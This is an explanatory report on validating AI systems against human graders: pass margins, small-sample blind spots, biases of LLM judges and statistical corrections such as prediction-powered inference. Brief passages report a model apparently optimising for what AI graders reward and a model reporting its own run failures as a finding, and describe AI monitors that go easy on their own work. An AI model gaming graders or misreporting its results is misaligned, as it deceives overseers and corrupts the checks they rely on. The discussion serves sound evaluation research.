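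A test on a small sample will often miss rare but serious failures. Suppose one school essay in 1,000 describes abuse at home, and a human grader would alert someone. A test on 100 essays has a 90% chance of including no such essay. If it did include one, missing it would change the model's result by at most one percentage point. In Texas, if the software scored these essays confidently and nothing else about them looked unusual, people would read only about one in ten of them, through the random check. An organisation can test for known dangers of this kind by collecting a separate set of serious cases with its own pass mark, as Anthropic did in effect when it planted dangerous commands.

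A model can also pass overall while failing on one part of a task. Two models passed on the skin-lesion images, but they did well on questions about colour and struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. The overall result would mislead a clinic that needed to know about borders.

The same can happen with groups of people. Omar and colleagues examined a dataset in which 123 people had rated whether chatbot conversations were safe. Four models passed when the test used everyone's ratings, but only one passed in all 13 demographic groups. The other three narrowly failed against the ratings of the 22 Latinx annotators. With 13 tests and such small shortfalls, chance may explain some of the failures, but they are still a good reason to collect more ratings from that group before using those models to judge safety.

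### Who chooses the margin

The margin can decide the result. The scores from Ann, Ben and Cara lead to three different outcomes:

| Margin | Teachers the model beats | Winning rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Ben | 0.33 | Fails |
| 0.15 | Ann and Ben | 0.67 | Passes |
| 0.20 | All three | 1.00 | Passes |

Real data show the same pattern. When Calderon and colleagues varied the margin for four models, nearly all of them failed on every dataset at margins below 0.05 and passed at margins above 0.30.

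The researcher who wants to use the model chooses the margin. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.20 if the model would replace experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.10 for crowd workers, because experts cost more and tend to be more reliable. A larger saving can justify a larger loss of quality, but organisations often pay for experts because mistakes have serious consequences, and in those cases the rule allows the model the most room for error. They also list the consequences of mistakes among the reasons for choosing a different margin, and suggest requiring a higher winning rate when the stakes are high. An organisation replacing doctors or safety reviewers should give those considerations more weight than the rule of thumb does.

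AltRA-Test leaves less room for choice because it has a default margin, a 10% increase in disagreement. Omar and colleagues chose this figure because it let most of the better simulated models pass and very few of the worse ones. That is a good statistical reason, but it does not show that the added disagreement is acceptable in a particular use. The margin also grows as people disagree more, from 0.01 when human agreement is 0.90 to 0.08 when it is 0.20, so the test is more lenient when the human standard is less clear.

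Whether a loss is acceptable is a policy decision, because the people who save money are often not the people harmed by the errors. In Texas, the education agency pays fewer graders, while a child may get the wrong score. The agency used published thresholds, which makes it harder to adjust them to suit the results. But a general threshold doesn't account for the purpose of a particular test. A difference of 0.15 standard deviations may be harmless in a practice quiz but unacceptable in an exam required for graduation.

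Someone who does not benefit from the savings should therefore approve the margin before seeing any results. That person also needs to know what the margin means in practice. "Up to 44,000 students could lose a point on this question" is much easier to judge than "0.15 standard deviations", and parents and teachers could then say whether they accept the margin.

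## Errors in AI judges used to certify other systems

Once an organisation trusts an AI judge to grade as well as people do, it can use the judge's scores as evidence for ending human review of another system. The refund shop might have a language model check 10,000 of its software's decisions, find that 97% pass, and conclude that it no longer needs the clerks. If the judge is wrong, the evidence for removing the clerks is wrong too, and nobody will notice unless people grade some of the same decisions. Doctronic's 99.2% figure for matching treatment plans also depended on an AI judge.

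*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) made an early case for using language models as judges, on the grounds that human ratings of chatbots are costly and laborious. A judge can compare two answers or score one alone.

### What a 97% pass rate means

A pass rate of 97% looks like an error rate of 3%. But suppose people have examined some of the decisions and found that the judge passes 99% of good ones and 60% of bad ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the equation that connects these figures. If θ is the true share of good decisions, then

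0.97 = θ × 0.99 + (1 − θ) × 0.60

Solving for θ gives (0.97 − 0.60) ÷ (0.99 − 0.60) = 0.37 ÷ 0.39, or 94.9%, so the software gets 5.1% of decisions wrong. Over 100,000 requests a year, it makes about 2,100 more wrong decisions than the shop expects.

| | Judge passes | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good decisions | 9,392 | 95 | 9,487 |
| Bad decisions | 308 | 205 | 513 |
| Total | 9,700 | 300 | 10,000 |

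A clerk who rechecked only the rejected decisions would find 205 of the 513 bad ones.

The result depends heavily on the 60% figure. If the judge passes a share *f* of bad decisions, the error rate is 0.02 ÷ (0.99 − *f*).

| Share of bad decisions the judge passes | Software's true error rate |
|---|---|
| 40% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 4.1% |
| 60% | 5.1% |
| 70% | 6.9% |
| 80% | 10.5% |
| 90% | 22.2% |

The share of bad decisions that the judge passes is hard to measure because bad decisions are scarce. To find 50 of them at random, people would have to check about 975 decisions. If the judge had passed 30 of the 50, its true pass rate for bad decisions could be anywhere from 46% to 72%, and the software's error rate from 3.8% to 7.5%. The shop would get a narrower range for the error rate, 3.9% to 6.7%, by estimating it directly from the human checks, which found 50 bad decisions among 975.

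A small mistake in the 99% figure also matters. If the judge really passed 98% of good decisions, the software's error rate would be 2.6%.

*Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same relationship to test whether a system's failure rate is below a limit. This judge rejects 1% of good decisions and 40% of bad ones, so if the shop will accept at most 3% wrong decisions, the judge can reject at most 0.01 + (0.40 − 0.01) × 0.03, or about 2.2%, of all decisions. The shop would need an even lower rejection rate to allow for uncertainty in the judge's error rates.

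A judge's error rates can also vary with the type of decision. A judge might catch most wrongful refusals but few overpayments, so its average error rate would no longer be accurate for a shop whose mix of requests had changed. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimate and allows them to differ between groups of outputs.

### Order, length and the examples in the prompt

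A judge that compares two answers may favour one because of its position. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini strongly favoured the second answer. If the shop always showed such a judge the clerk's reply first and the software's second, the software could win comparisons it should have lost. The shop can largely prevent this by showing each pair in both orders and counting the result as a tie if the two verdicts differ.

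Verdicts can also be unstable for reasons other than position. When the researchers treated verdicts as probabilities, 43% of pairs had between a 20% and 80% chance of going either way, so repeating the test could change many results. With a Llama model as the judge and 120 comparisons, correcting for position raised the share of the best items found from 50% to 61%. Also choosing the comparisons more carefully raised it to 82%.

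Length can affect a judge even when it sees only one answer. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested judges for 12 biases, including a preference for longer answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo, now a very old model, was most susceptible to length and position, with scores of 66.0 and 52.8 compared with 35.2 overall. Newer and stronger models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were still highly susceptible to several biases. A judge might therefore pass a wrong refusal that comes with a long, polite explanation, even if it would fail the same refusal with a short one.

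The examples in a judge's instructions can also change how strict it is. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) found that a judge became more lenient when most of its worked examples had the answer "yes". Mostly "no" examples did not make it correspondingly stricter, although the experiment tried only one such set for each of two datasets. The lenient judge did not agree with people any better. Across all conditions, agreement between judge and human (kappa) was 0.17 to 0.36, compared with 0.69 between human annotators.

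A team could unintentionally raise its system's pass rate by trying several judge prompts and keeping the one whose verdicts looked most reasonable. Freezing the judge's prompt before the test would prevent this, much as IDx froze its software and cut-off before its trial. The team should also use the same version of the judge model throughout, since a new version may score the same work differently.

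### Judges that grade their own work

Choosing a judge is harder when the system under test is also a language model. Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025) quotes a hiring experiment in which models preferred résumés they had written over those written by people. The measured bias was 68% to 88% across the major models, even after controlling for quality.

Testing a judge on stored examples can hide its bias toward its own work. *Self attribution bias when AI monitors go easy on themselves* describes an experiment in which models judged whether code was correct. On stored examples from another source, the judge scored 0.99 at telling correct code from faulty code, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. When the model judged code it had just written, the score fell to 0.89. A company that relied on the first test would overestimate how well its judge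 works in use. The bias was weaker when one model judged another's work.

Researchers disagree about why AI judges prefer their own output. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, ask whether the preference is harmful or reflects the better work of stronger models. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) notes that some favouritism persists after researchers account for quality, and that a model may favour familiar text or may both write and reward a particular style. The cause matters because a judge that favours a style will also favour other models that write in that style, so replacing it with a judge from another company may not help.

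### Mistakes that models share

Even a judge with no preference for its own work can approve another system's mistakes if it would have made them too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes on multiple-choice questions with known answers. Among 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. In a set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company tended to have more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

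Suppose an AI judge answers 1,000 questions, gets 900 right, and marks another system's answer correct whenever it matches the judge's own. The judge grades two systems that share some of its mistakes.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the system gets right | 800 | 950 |
| Both system and judge right | 780 | 890 |
| Both wrong | 80 | 40 |
| Same wrong answer (60% of those) | 48 | 24 |
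| Judge's score for the system | 82.8% | 91.4% |
| True score | 80.0% | 95.0% |

The judge overrates the weaker system because it accepts the mistakes they share, and underrates the stronger one because it marks 60 correct answers as wrong. Kim and colleagues found this pattern in real models, with some of the largest overestimates for models from the judge's own company. A certifier is therefore most likely to make the dangerous error of overrating a system when a strong model judges a weaker, cheaper one from the same family, which is a natural way to save money.

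Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine judges grade the written answers of 39 models without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. In a multiple-choice version of the test, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%, so the judge ranked the two models in the wrong order.

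To see whether similarity explained such results, Goel and colleagues calculated how far each pair of models agreed beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

All nine AI judges in the study gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. The correlation between similarity and score was still 0.35 to 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. Across 130 models, the more capable ones also made more similar mistakes. The study doesn't establish that similarity causes higher scores, since nobody knows how to make a model less similar to a judge without also changing its ability. It also measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions.

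Adding AI judges helps less when their errors are correlated. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. By a standard formula, *k* judges with an average correlation *r* are worth *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) independent ones, so these ten were worth about 3.5. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be worth fewer than five. In up to 28% of the comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another only because the analysis ignored shared errors.

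Using a different kind of AI judge may not avoid these errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with cheaper, faster decision models and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident mistakes. Some of these shared mistakes may instead be faults in the human grades used as the reference standard, since the graders may have followed unwritten conventions or disagreed with each other.

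### Correcting the judge with human labels

A method called prediction-powered inference can remove a judge's bias without identifying its cause. People grade a small random sample that the judge has also graded, and the average difference between their scores corrects the judge's average on a much larger set. In symbols, the estimated share of good decisions is

θ̂ = (1/*N*) Σ *s̃*ᵢ + (1/*n*) Σ (*s*ⱼ − *s̃*ⱼ)

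Here *s̃* is the judge's score (1 for a pass and 0 for a rejection) and *s* is the human score. The first sum covers the *N* decisions that only the judge has graded, and the second covers the *n* decisions that both the judge and people have graded.

Suppose the judge passes 97.0% of 10,000 refund decisions. Clerks grade another 500 without seeing its verdicts. They pass 469 of these (93.8%) and the judge passes 480 (96.0%), so the correction is −2.2 points, which lowers the estimate from 97.0% to 94.8%. The human sample alone would have given 93.8%. The judge passed a smaller share of the 500 than of the 10,000, which suggests that the 500 decisions were slightly worse than average, and the method adjusts for this.

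The method is unbiased even if the judge is poor, provided that people grade a random sample correctly. But a poor judge adds noise and can make the estimate less precise than the human sample alone. An improved version therefore takes a weighted average:

θ̂(λ) = λ × (corrected judge estimate) + (1 − λ) × (human estimate)

The best weight, λ, depends on how closely the judge's scores follow the human ones. For a judge that passes 99% of good decisions and 60% of bad ones, λ is about 0.62, so the shop's estimate becomes 94.4%. The margin of error falls from about ±1.9 points with the 500 human labels alone to ±1.7. Adding the 10,000 judge scores reduces the margin about as much as adding 160 human labels would.

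### Why a judge may only halve the human work

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that no unbiased method using the same kind of data can do better than this small gain. Even with unlimited judge scores, a judge can at most multiply the value of each human label by 1 ÷ (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the correct ones. For the shop's judge, ρ² is about 0.25, so the maximum is 1.34. The shop would therefore need at least about 750 human labels to get the precision of 1,000.

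Dorner and colleagues consider a judge that is no better than the system it grades. They assume that the judge agrees with the correct score at least half the time, but no more often than the system gives a good output. Then ρ² cannot exceed 0.5 and the multiplier cannot exceed 2, so the judge can at most halve the number of human labels needed.

A judge that passes every decision would agree with the correct score exactly as often as the system is right. A judge that meets the assumption is therefore no more accurate than one that passes everything, but it may still provide useful information. For example, if 50 of 1,000 decisions are bad, a judge that rejects all 50 along with 50 good ones is right 95% of the time, the same as the system. Its scores would multiply the value of human labels by 1.9, very close to the limit.

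The shop's judge is slightly better than the software: it gets 96.0% of decisions right, compared with 94.9% for the software. Dorner and colleagues extend their result to such cases. A judge that makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the system can multiply the value of labels by at most 2/ε, which is about 2.5 here. The actual figure is much lower, at 1.34, so the limit does not predict the likely saving.

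The result also assumes that people label a simple random sample, that their labels are correct, and that judging is about as hard as doing the task. The last assumption is reasonable for a multiple-choice question, which the judge has to answer itself, but not for a program that the judge can run to see whether it works. A judge can reduce human labeling further where checking is much easier than doing the task, or where the judge is much stronger than the system it grades. Sampling some kinds of output more heavily can also help, though in the researchers' experiments this rarely more than doubled the value of labels.

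The main experiments mostly agreed with the theory. With pass-or-fail scores on a test of general knowledge, the multiplier exceeded 2 only when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. When the judge could express its confidence as a probability, the multiplier also rose slightly above 2 for a model about 5% less accurate than the judge. In earlier studies by other researchers, the gain was rarely more than 50%.

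These labels are still needed even when a judge has high agreement with people. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with 96% agreement can still score a system up to four points too high or too low. Unless more is known about its errors, it could rank two systems in the wrong order if their true scores were less than eight points apart. The true scores of the shop's software and its clerks are probably closer than that.

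### Judges in AI developers' own work

AI developers use judges well before they decide whether to release a model. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes how judges are used to compare models, filter machine-written training data, and supply the rewards used to train models. If a developer trains a model on one judge's rewards and then tests it with a similar judge, the model may score well partly because it learned to satisfy such judges. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra "seems very good at going after what an AI grader will regard highly", which may not match what the user wants. This is one commentator's impression, but an AI judge would be badly placed to detect such a failure.

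Models can also make mistakes when they run tests. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tests of AI models on everyday work at the research group Epoch AI. In one, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models. It gave them too little room to reply, so 22% of the runs produced no answer, and it then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. In a test for dangerous abilities, the same mistake could make a capable model look harmless. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in a later round, which included those two models, none of the six models tested met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

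An AI judge's test results may be partly circular. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports agreement figures for 54 sets of code, but human experts scored only 15 of them, and a model calibrated on those scores labelled the other 39. The judge and the agents it graded also came from the same model family. The paper discloses both weaknesses, but a manager who saw only the agreement rate would probably assume that people had supplied all the reference scores.

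Whoever signs off on a system should ask for the human labels behind the judge's score and find out how many there are, who made them, and whether they cover the version awaiting approval. The team that built the system should not be the only source of these answers, because it chose the judge and benefits if the system passes.

### The case for AI judges

The best argument for AI judges is that they can review every decision. If the shop's software makes ten very large overpayments in 100,000 requests, a random human check of 500 will probably miss them all. An AI judge that read every decision and rejected 40% of the bad ones would catch about four of the ten. It can find individual errors like these even though its average score may need correction.

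Human graders are also inconsistent and expensive. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of business decisions, concludes that human evaluation is the best way to assess open-ended work, but acknowledges that a different panel would produce different numbers. Testing a newer model fairly would require the same experts, who may not be available. An organisation can run the same AI judge on each new version of a system overnight, although the judge's verdicts may vary too.

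Human graders also have some of the same biases. Goel and colleagues cite evidence that human annotators can favour longer answers or answers in certain positions. The limit that Dorner and colleagues proved also applies to crowd workers who are less accurate than the system they grade. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, the automated check did far better than the human testers. An organisation should compare an AI judge with the people who would do the grading, who may be tired and in a hurry.

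Some judges are good enough for a particular task. In one test in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, a leading model found all the top-ranked items for about 42 cents, though correcting a cheaper judge was better value when a few misses were acceptable. Doctronic's study showed that a judge's errors do not always favour the system.

### Other models, planted errors and human samples

Using a judge from a different model family is inexpensive and reduces the risk that it will favour its own work. Hiding who wrote an answer can also help. *Self Preference Undermines LM Evaluation* (Feng, 2025) found that some changes that disguised authorship made judges more accurate, but others did not help. Neither remedy removes mistakes that models from different companies share.

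A panel of AI judges may be more or less accurate than a single judge, and an organisation cannot tell which beforehand. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that the best judge on a panel outperformed the panel as a whole, because the votes of weaker, closely correlated judges diluted its better verdicts. The paper also cites earlier research in which a panel of smaller, varied models did better than one large judge on six datasets. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure each judge's accuracy, find the mistakes the judges share, and choose a voting method before applying it to new data.

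Planting errors takes less work than finding real ones to estimate what share of bad outputs a judge passes. The shop could write 200 bad decisions and mix them in with real ones, instead of checking 975 decisions to find 50 bad ones. If the judge passed 120 of the planted decisions, its pass rate for such errors would be between 53% and 67%. Using the other figures in the example, the software's error rate would then be between 4.4% and 6.2%, if the 99% figure were exact.

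Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. If a judge passed 60% of planted errors but 80% of real ones, the shop would estimate an error rate of 5.1% when the true rate was 10.5%. The risk is greater if another language model writes the planted errors, since it may not think of mistakes that both it and the judge tend to overlook. Past complaints and errors found by clerks are better material. Planting errors is most useful for showing that a judge is bad, and a good result still needs support from real cases.

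A random sample graded by people is the only one of these remedies that can reveal errors every model misses. The graders should not see the judge's verdict, and they need any facts the judge lacked, such as the delivery date missing from the shop's order screen. Kim and colleagues recommend using correct answers to calibrate each combination of judge and model, so the shop should have people grade a new sample when it changes the judge or the refund software.

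Human grading can also support automation. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from its tests because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

The sample size depends mainly on the precision an organisation needs, and hardly at all on how many decisions its system makes. At two minutes each, grading 1,000 refund decisions takes 33 hours, while reviewing every decision takes 3,300 hours a year. The shop could grade a new sample every quarter in 4% of the time full review takes. If each case instead took a specialist half an hour, a sample of 1,000 would take 500 hours, and using a good judge to halve that time would be worthwhile.
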